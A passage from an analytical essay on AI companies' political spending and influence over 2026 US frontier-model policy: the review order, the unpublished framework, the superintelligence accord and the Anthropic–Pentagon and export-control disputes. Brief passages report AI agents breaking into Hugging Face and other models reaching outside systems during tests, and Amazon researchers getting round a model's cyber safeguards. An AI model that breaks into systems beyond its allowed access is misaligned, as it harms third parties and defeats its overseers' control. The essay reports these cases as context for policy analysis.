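The networks spent more cautiously after the primaries. By October 26 Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, although it had $34 million in cash. Sledge calculated that 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign finance experts told him the committees had realised how unpopular AI was.

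In November, the AI committees lost their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost (Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", but it had an obvious interest in seeing them that way. Democrats won control of Congress, helped by voters' anger about data centres (Chow (2026), *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Some of the Republicans the committees backed probably lost because of the swing against their party, regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

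The AI industry modeled its committees on the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, and the two industries' committees together spent $250 million. In the 12 competitive races with a result by the morning after the election, the side they backed lost nine. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side in these races and $28.3 million on the winning side (White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Much of the money in these races probably came from crypto, since the AI committees had mostly stayed out of close races.

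White's later post-mortem, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), notes that the committees won every race in which their candidates were already certain to win. Money spent on a safe seat can't change who wins, but it may earn the goodwill of the member of Congress who fills it.

Election spending can also influence politicians without changing a result. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and election results would not show that. Legislators may instead have learned from the November defeats that they can safely defy the industry. Either way, the donors aimed their spending at Congress, which suggests that they took the prospect of a statute seriously.

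### Research and test results

Officials who want to know what a frontier model can do depend largely on the company that built it. The company usually decides which tests to run, how much effort to put into them and which results to publish. Suppose a model can break into a computer network, but only with the right software tools. A company that tests it without those tools can truthfully report that the model failed, and an official who sees only the report cannot tell that the model would have succeeded with them.

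Experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed gave several examples of companies withholding information. OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, while other developers were still releasing such details. Companies also disclosed little about their training data. They may have wanted to keep secrets from competitors rather than regulators, but officials knew less either way. CAISI's voluntary testing agreements give the government an independent view of some models.

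Universities are not fully independent of the industry either. Few can afford the computing power needed to study large models, so academics often work with the companies that own it. One expert thought this favours research useful to those companies over purely exploratory work. Companies also fund laboratories, professorships and conferences. They can support researchers who already agree with them, so that officials hear more from one side of the debate even though each researcher may be sincere.

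Public comments are a rare written record of the evidence companies give the government. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI issued by 10 federal agencies. They used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited and checked the results against comments they had labelled by hand.

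Businesses cited less evidence than most other groups. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Comments of the same length from civil society groups and universities cited more than twice as many, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means to what Wagner calls information capture.

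Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work. More than half of all commenters did so at least once, but 38 organisations accounted for 55 per cent of these citations. Ten of the 38 were businesses and 13 were civil society groups. However, about 64 per cent of businesses' citations to their own research were to preprints, papers that had not yet been peer reviewed.

The study is better evidence against one version of information capture than against the whole theory. Wagner was concerned about the volume of material, but Tran and colleagues compared comments of equal length and removed attached reports. A company can also make technical claims about its own model without citing anything, and officials may have no way to check them. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses, so companies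 may leave some of the formal argument to them. The study did not test whether any comment changed a rule.

### Moves between government and industry

People move in both directions between AI companies and the government. Dean Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as a White House adviser, and later joined OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, went to Anthropic. In the other direction, Sriram Krishnan left the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to advise the Trump White House on AI. Michael Kratsios left the first Trump administration for Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, and returned to government in 2025 as the president's science adviser.

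Wei and colleagues report two earlier cases. Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. In the United States, a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI, though it might well have had two without this hire, given its size and role in the industry.

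Cédric O's case is more troubling, because he had a personal stake in the company the exemption would have helped. Ball's move is much weaker evidence of improper influence. He had written sceptically about AI regulation before he joined the government, and he went to a think tank before joining OpenAI. OpenAI may have hired him because it liked his views and his knowledge of Washington. Showing that the prospect of a job had affected his work in office would require evidence such as early talks with the company or a sudden change in his advice.

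The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in early 2024, though several expected it to matter more once the government began to enforce AI rules. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because most leading experts either had ties to the industry or wanted to work in it later.

The same shortage is the best argument for allowing such moves. An official who has built frontier models is more likely to notice that a company's test was too easy, or that its objection to a rule is an excuse. Former officials can help a company understand what the government needs. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing with witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired former officials who had worked against cybercrime. According to the staffer, the witnesses offered "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company.

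Companies can also help pay for technical posts inside government. The staffer thought that extra technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes made the most extreme regulation less likely. An engineer might talk a legislator out of a requirement that no company could meet, or out of one that would have worked.

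## How did AI companies shape White House policy on frontier models?

AI companies have taken part in almost every White House decision on frontier models since 2023. In July of that year, seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, voluntarily promised President Biden that they would test new models before release, partly with outside experts, protect the models from theft, and share information about risks. Eight more companies joined in September. The companies faced no penalty for breaking these promises, which they meant to keep until regulations on much the same subjects took effect.

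The companies may have hoped to forestall regulation, but three months later, in October 2023, Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. The order still relied heavily on voluntary commitments, and Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* calls it light-touch. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The commitments do not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because they added restraints where there had been almost none. The revocation is a better candidate, since technology groups had opposed the order and revoking it moved policy towards the industry's interests. But the 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal, so an analyst would have to show that companies led the party to make that promise.

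### The order Trump declined to sign

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave only selected organisations access. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting about the model. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that the government might license AI models much as it approves medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him, and officials began work on a voluntary scheme.

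Officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the plans early, around the end of April, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On May 19 the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, briefed a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Reflection AI (Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026)). The draft let developers give the government access to a new model for up to 90 days before release. Gulf News, citing The Information, reported that technology companies tried to cut this to 14 days. But they seem to have accepted the scheme in principle. TechCentral.ie quoted an official saying the White House had "a commitment from all of them" to comply.

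The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on the afternoon of May 21. It cancelled the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way to Washington.

David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, played the clearest part in this. He had attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly indicated he would not oppose it. On the eve of the ceremony, he began objecting that a later administration could make the voluntary review mandatory. The next morning he called Trump, "unbeknownst to anybody", one official told reporters. According to TechCentral.ie, Sacks did not respond to a request for comment.

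Accounts conflict over whether Musk and Zuckerberg influenced Trump's decision not to sign the order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The Washington Post reported that their calls had convinced him not to sign. Musk called this false, writing that "the President only spoke to me after declining to sign" and that he still did not know what was in the order. Meta also said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only after the president had dropped the order.

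If these denials are accurate, neither man's call caused the cancellation, but pressure could still have come by other routes. Semafor reported that Musk and others had appealed to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office, and that OpenAI supported the order.

### What changed by June 2

Twelve days later, without a ceremony, Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The table compares it with the leaked draft, as described by Frazier and Rozenshtein and in Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

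| Term | Draft of May | Order of June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government access | Up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Mandatory licensing | Not authorised | Not authorised, in the same words |
| Deciding which models count | The National Security Agency (NSA) leads a classified benchmarking process | The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials, using a classified benchmarking process |
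| Finding and fixing software flaws | A clearinghouse led by the Treasury | A clearinghouse led by the Treasury |

The new 30-day period comes before a model's release to "other trusted partners", organisations that get it early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, and not before its public release, as many news reports said. If a developer gave the government 30 days and its partners another 14, the public would get the model 44 days after the government did. Under the draft, that gap could have been 104 days.

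Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying releases (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*). He may have been right about the practical difference, since a company could probably fit a 30-day review into its final preparations but would find a 90-day one harder. Frazier and Rozenshtein cited Neil Chilson, an AI policy specialist at the Abundance Institute, who noted that developers had recently released six models within three months. They also doubted whether CAISI had the staff to review so many.

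Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with more than the shorter period. Its source says he also secured voluntary terms when others wanted mandatory ones, and that he and Ryan Baasch, a deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for the clause against licensing. But the May draft already contained both the voluntary terms and the clause, so Sacks may have won them earlier or defended them against late changes. Comparing the texts confirms only one major concession, the 60-day cut.

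Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the signed order as an important step, though it changed little for them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that most major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. The order mainly extended this practice to more agencies. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

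The administration presented the light terms as a deliberate choice. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contrasted Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with the administration's cooperation with industry, and argued that overseeing every new model would chill free speech and innovation.

Voluntary terms can still leave officials with a lot of power. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told the Associated Press that he broadly supported the order but worried about the NSA director's freedom to choose which models to examine. He warned that the government could "weaponize" that freedom against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic (Newsday, 2026).

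### Why did Trump cancel the first signing?

Trump told reporters that he had disliked parts of the draft and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. A source told Axios that he "just hates regulation". This helps explain how one call could change his mind, but not why he had planned to sign the draft or why he signed a nearly identical order twelve days later.

Quarrels between agencies may have weakened support for the draft. Kahn describes a dispute between the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department, which wanted CAISI to keep its leading role in testing. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, summarises a Politico report of three camps among Trump's advisers. Sacks wanted few restrictions, Wiles and Bessent favoured a voluntary scheme, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions because he feared that foreign adversaries could use the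 models as weapons. A technology industry source asked Axios why the Treasury should lead on software flaws when other agencies had more experience. But the June order kept the Treasury and the NSA in their leading roles. Those roles would probably have changed if a fight over who was in charge had stopped the signing.

Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports a more mundane explanation from some sources, who said that several of the chief executives could not attend. That might explain a new date for the ceremony, but it would not explain a shorter review.

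The change to 30 days is much more consistent with industry pressure. Companies had asked to cut the period from 90 days to 14, and they got most of that reduction. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that AI companies and Sacks had warned that 90 days was too burdensome, and that Trump approved the revised text once he felt it had enough "industry buy-in". The result resembles the compromises in Peltzman's model, in which an official gives an industry part of what it wants and keeps something for everyone else.

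Companies also helped to revive the order. According to WIRED, executives at several of the largest firms told officials that they could not delay it forever, because the models were becoming more powerful. Wiles worked with Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to bring it back. Bessent had a diplomatic reason to want the order. He hoped to discuss a similar framework with China but had to wait for the administration to settle its own policy.

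The president therefore most likely stopped on May 21 because he already disliked regulation and Sacks gave him a reason to stop. The evidence that Musk or Zuckerberg decided the outcome is weaker, because both sides of that dispute rely on statements that outsiders can't check.

Whether this was capture depends first on how one measures the public interest. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release, and some 87 per cent wanted it to be able to block those that threatened national security. By that measure, even the May draft gave the public too little, and the cancellation made things worse for twelve days. A cost-benefit analysis would need to estimate how many serious flaws officials would find between the thirtieth and ninetieth days and how much the delay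 would harm users, but there is no public estimate of either.

Carpenter and Moss also require effective action by the industry, and companies' efforts to shorten the review probably qualify. The cancellation is harder to classify, because Sacks is both a technology investor and an adviser to the president. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models the scheme was most likely to cover, supported the order. If the shorter review does make the public less safe, it would be what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, because the public still got a testing scheme it would otherwise have lacked.

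Companies still faced government intervention after the cancellation. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that it left in place what Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, had called an "opaque and essentially lawless" alternative, in which officials gained access to models through back channels on terms that varied by case. Within weeks of the June signing, officials also put export controls on two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit a launch. These actions gave companies a reason to join a voluntary review even if they disliked it.

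### An unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework with AI developers. A White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). But Semafor reported on August 4 that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be true if the companies had seen only an early version.

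Officials presented the framework to companies at the White House later that day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended, according to *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google also attended, and cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room when officials discussed the framework. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so even the companies that saw it had to rely largely on memory.

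People familiar with the meetings have described these terms, mainly to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- The framework covers closed models, which developers keep under their own control, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.
- It leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, and explicitly avoids restricting them after release.
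- A developer may give the government up to 30 days to review a model, preferably in a version close to the one it will release.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, only some employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

The limit on employees could be a significant burden. Nolan interprets it as applying to the developer's own staff, who often use a new model for months before the public can. If she is right, a company that volunteers for review would lose some use of its best model for up to a month. An industry that fully controlled the framework probably would not have chosen this term.

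Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that industry sent back edits to a draft of the framework. The final version had no process for companies to report publicly on harm that a model causes before its release. The gap was conspicuous because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. But the June order had not asked for such a process, so its absence does not show that companies had it removed. To find out what the edits changed, researchers would have to compare the drafts, as Haeder and Yackee did with federal rules, but the White House has not published any of them.

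The exemption for open models helped some companies more than others. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, advocates open models, and he met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before the meeting, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The timing alone does not show that he asked for the exemption. There was also a practical case for exempting open models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said that a scheme for cooperation before release "was never going to be the right tool" for open models from China. A source added that American developers join partly to stay on good terms with the government, which Chinese developers do not care about. Smaller American developers of open models had mixed feelings about the exemption, since customers might prefer closed models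 that the government had reviewed.

The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it would keep the framework private. An official told Axios only that the government had no duty to broadcast everything unclassified. The June order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework. Officials could have had good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, since details of the tests might help attackers and developers would want to protect their trade secrets. The order promised developers confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property.

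Those reasons would justify removing some passages, but not withholding the whole document. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right made this point in a letter to Trump on September 9 (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). The framework was still unpublished at that point, although officials had told companies in August that they would hold a public event to promote it. MeriTalk reported that a group of senators had also asked for a public process and wanted a statute to support it.

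There is no public evidence that companies asked for secrecy, and some disliked it. Semafor reported industry concern that firms that were not briefed would not volunteer because they knew too little about the terms. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". He feared it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy, whereas an industry that controlled its regulator would normally want the opposite.

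Carpenter and Moss's test gives no clear result here. The edits show that companies acted deliberately, but outsiders can't tell without the text whether those edits moved the framework away from the public interest. The companies that attended could also use their knowledge of the terms to prepare their models for review, whether or not they had sought that advantage.

### The White House accord

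By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The same day, opponents blocked an AI bill in the Senate.

The accord's first layer of control is the company's own monitoring for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure their models do not break into technical systems in unintended ways. The internal team, the outside auditor and the staff who run the controls all report to a board committee, which should see that the company fixes any problems. Mascellino reports that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

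The accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. Such a company might lose the trust of customers or the president, but Trump has not said what he would do about a breach. The companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord leaves room for a later law, with the remark that "it may make sense to codify these steps".

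Trump justified the voluntary terms by saying that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". Earlier that day he had promised never to stifle AI's growth. Vice President JD Vance also praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei was more guarded, saying that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Outside experts were divided. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society wanted legal liability and regulation because the public suffers the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

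The companies also had a political reason to sign. Trump said the executives had also agreed to reduce local opposition to data centres by giving more money to schools or lowering energy costs. Maxwell and colleagues' theory predicts such promises when the public is becoming organised enough to win a law. That condition seems to have held, with an election five weeks away and voters angry about data centres. But the companies were under pressure from the president too. Basu describes Trump as having "extracted" the compact from them, and a company that had seen what export controls did to Anthropic might not have wanted to refuse.

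Since then, the government has announced more activity than the companies have. On October 4, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The White House task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That period would end in mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The last topic could cover the accord's promises, but a report on risks would not replace checking whether six companies have hired auditors and set up board committees.

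The accord did not repeal or weaken any existing rule, so by itself it is not a shift away from the public interest. If the companies keep their promises, the public gains outside audits that no federal law requires. The accord could still be part of capture if the companies used it to prevent a stricter law that would have served the public better. Showing this would require evidence that the companies signed for that purpose and that legislators dropped or weakened a bill because of the accord. The failure of a Senate bill on the same day is not enough, since senators may have opposed the bill for their own reasons.

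The new Congress will provide a better test in 2027. A bill that made the accord's four layers mandatory would require little more of signatories that already complied, and it would also bind rivals that had not signed. If the signatories still lobbied against it, that would suggest they valued the freedom to stop complying.

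## What does executive discretion cost the companies?

Officials who can spare a company can also threaten it. Fred McChesney, an American law professor, built a theory on this point in 1987. Stigler had described industries that pay politicians for benefits such as protection from competitors. McChesney argued that politicians can also gain by threatening a company's existing profits and then accepting payment to leave them alone. He called this rent extraction.

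### Payment for doing nothing

Suppose a proposed rule would cost a company $300 million and has a 50 per cent chance of taking effect. The company should be willing to pay up to $150 million to make sure the rule fails. If it pays and officials drop the rule, the company is worse off than if nobody had proposed it, even though outsiders may conclude that industry has defeated regulation.

One of McChesney's examples was the American used-car trade. In 1975 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to write rules for used-car dealers. In 1980 Congress gave itself the power to veto the commission's rules, and the following year the commission issued a used-car rule that dealers thought expensive. Dealers lobbied hard and gave money to members of Congress, who vetoed the rule in 1982. Legislators had collected donations for removing a burden they had ordered themselves. But this doesn't prove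 that they planned it, since some may have changed their minds when they learned what the rule would cost.

A threat against a whole industry may raise little money, because each company would like the others to pay. A threat against one company avoids this problem. Congress seldom legislates against a single company, and the Constitution forbids it from punishing one by statute, but an agency can often choose its target. Executive discretion therefore lets a company seek favours for itself, but also exposes it to threats aimed at it alone.

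A company is easier to threaten once it has spent money it cannot recover. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Suppose a developer expects to spend $5 billion on a model and then earn $6 billion from it, after running costs, in the 12 months before a better model replaces it. Before spending anything, the developer would abandon the project if officials demanded more than the expected profit of $1 billion. Once it has spent the $5 billion, it would give up almost $6 billion to be allowed to release the model.

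If the income would otherwise arrive evenly, each month of delay costs $500 million, so a two-month delay alone eliminates the whole profit. The loss is the same whether officials want a concession or have found a real danger. A developer that expects such delays may invest less, or spend more on staying friendly with officials.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over a contract. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, on terms that prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

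On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that he would otherwise designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or an essential supplier.

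This comes close to rent extraction, although the Pentagon demanded a contract term rather than money. A buyer may insist on its own terms and go elsewhere if the seller refuses, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. But Hegseth threatened Anthropic with much more than the loss of a customer.

Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried. One partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for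 2026.

The Pentagon faced a hold-up problem too, because armed forces that depend on one supplier's model are vulnerable if the supplier withholds or changes the next version. The Pentagon said in a memorandum that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, and that this raised doubts about whether the software would keep working. Anthropic replied that it could not see, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The government had no evidence to the contrary and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with future versions.

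### What the courts would and would not stop

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Congress had assigned challenges under them to different courts. Anthropic sued in both on March 9. The table compares the outcomes, based on the California order and, for the appeals court in Washington, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| | Designation under the 2010 law | Designation under the 2018 law |
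|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
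| Advance notice | The government had to give it | Urgency justified giving it afterwards |
| Result | Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 | A panel ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25 |

Lin relied heavily on the government's conduct. The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic for years without recording any supply chain concern, and it prepared the factual case only after Hegseth had announced the decision. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, the official who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat emailed Amodei to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company.

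The appeals judges said they did not disagree with her reading of the 2010 law. But they read the 2018 law more broadly, so that even a supplier with good intentions could be a risk. In their view, Anthropic's ability to shape Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version was enough to make it one. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking designation.

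On October 13, Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

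Courts did protect Anthropic from the broadest measures. Lin temporarily blocked them on March 26, four weeks after the first announcement, and the government's purchasing agency restored access to Anthropic's products on April 3. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an account of the litigation, reports that the government also acknowledged that military contractors could still use Claude in their commercial work.

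But no court ordered the Pentagon to buy anything. Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using Claude, and she left them free to end their contracts lawfully. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the military's choice of technology during an active conflict. Anthropic then waited more than five months for a decision, which went against it.

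### A model withdrawn in one evening

Relations had improved by April, when Anthropic worked with security agencies on the limited release of Mythos. On June 9 it launched Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use, with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A source close to the company told reporters that Anthropic had notified the government about the release several times and that nobody had objected.

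Amazon's researchers then found a way round some of the safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Their sources say Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all developers' frontier models.

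His call was probably not the only cause. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One of those added was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

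At about 1 p.m. on June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. It did not comply, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not check its users' nationality, the export control in effect barred everyone, and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

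Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger in detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow technique that exposed a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who also thought the response was disproportionate. She said the researchers had asked questions that people defending a system would normally ask.

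Officials saw a more serious problem. They told Axios that Mythos was more dangerous than any other model, and that they had to strengthen the government's own defences before similar models spread. A source familiar with their thinking said Anthropic could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access, but had dismissed the problem. The officials' concern is plausible because Anthropic itself had called this class of models too dangerous for general release without safeguards, but outsiders can't settle the technical dispute without the full evidence.

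Anthropic's engineers went to Washington that weekend, but the talks stalled within days. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. On June 26 the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved companies. It kept Fable 5 blocked for longer and later lifted the remaining controls.

The episode fits the hold-up problem better than rent extraction. Officials could impose heavy losses on a company that had already paid for its models, but there is no public evidence that they wanted money or a political favour. They demanded stronger safeguards, which might have benefited the public. A lawsuit would have been a poor remedy, even though Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thought the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic waited four weeks for its first relief in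 the Pentagon case, whereas in June it recovered part of its business after two weeks of negotiation.

### Amazon's several interests

Amazon had reasons both to protect Anthropic and to worry about it. It had invested about $13 billion in the company, which was preparing to go public, and Anthropic had promised to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services, according to the Miami Herald. A long ban would have threatened the value of both. But Amazon also develops its own AI models, so a setback for Anthropic could bring it customers. A powerful hacking tool could also endanger the computer systems Amazon runs for many businesses and government bodies.

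These interests don't show why Jassy spoke up. An investor that learns of a flaw could want it fixed before it leads to a costly attack, and Amazon had already told Anthropic about this one. Jassy almost certainly knew that relations between Anthropic and the administration were tense, but Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether he expected export controls. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice about security risks and that it keeps such discussions private.

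Whatever Jassy intended, competitors could learn from this episode that a security report can take a rival's product off the market within two days. A self-serving report may contain the same technical finding as an honest one. Officials who act within hours have little time to ask whether other models share the flaw, the question that would matter most to the target's competitors.

### OpenAI's limited launch and the fear of speaking out

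Two weeks later, officials put similar pressure on OpenAI, asking it to restrict GPT-5.6 even though the company had a much better relationship with the administration. The Next Web, which calls the model Sol, reports that only about 20 government-approved partners received it at first.

Saif Khan, who had advised the Commerce Department under Biden, said the two interventions amounted to "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" and would soon hurt companies' profits. This seems exaggerated, because officials had restricted two developers and both could still serve approved customers. More convincingly, he attributed the confusion to officials having dismissed the risks for so long that they had not hired the experts they needed. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser about to join OpenAI, called the administration's concerns entirely legitimate but thought it was probably overreacting.

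Most executives complained anonymously, fearing that officials would respond to public lobbying with export controls or other restrictions. An adviser to several frontier developers said the companies seemed to be "walking on eggshells". PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes the same worry. A person familiar with the export controls told Axios that companies would now avoid crossing the White House.

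Companies can reduce the risk of retaliation by speaking through others. Four technology trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed another in their personal capacities. Anthropic objected under its own name, and officials still eased its export controls two weeks later. Retaliation is therefore not automatic, but fear of it can distort the evidence on what companies want, because a developer that doesn't criticize executive discretion may like it or may be afraid to complain.

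### Did Nvidia buy a favour or pay a toll?

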